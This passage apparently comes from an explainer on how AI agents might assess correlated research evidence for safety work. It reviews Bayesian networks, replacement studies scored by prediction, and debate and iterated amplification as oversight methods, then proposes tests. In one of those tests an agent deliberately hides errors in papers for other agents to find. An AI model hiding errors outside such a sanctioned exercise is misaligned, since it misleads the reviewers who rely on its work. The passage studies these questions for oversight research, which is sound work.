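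The remedies considered are all incomplete. Safety engineers already use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on each other, but a diagram can include only the connections somebody has noticed. An agent could choose a few key papers so there is less to combine, but then the assessment depends on which papers it chose.

Another idea is for one agent to replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to contain its findings. A second agent would score the new studies by how well it can use them to predict the original conclusions. People could then check the evidence more thoroughly, but the score rewards agreement with the original research, including any error the original studies share.

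Researchers could also use AI to help people judge the evidence. Debate and iterated amplification both break a hard question into parts that people can judge more easily. Bowkis and colleagues object that existing versions have no good way to recombine the parts when the answers are probabilities that depend on each other. The two techniques therefore share a weakness that is not among Dung and Mai's seven failure modes.

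One proposed test would check whether agents can combine correlated evidence at all, using sets of related events with known outcomes. A second would use completed research projects that are too recent for the agents to have seen in training. In a third, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would use its own agents to look for them. This test would show which errors reviewers miss, but only among the kinds that somebody thought to plant.
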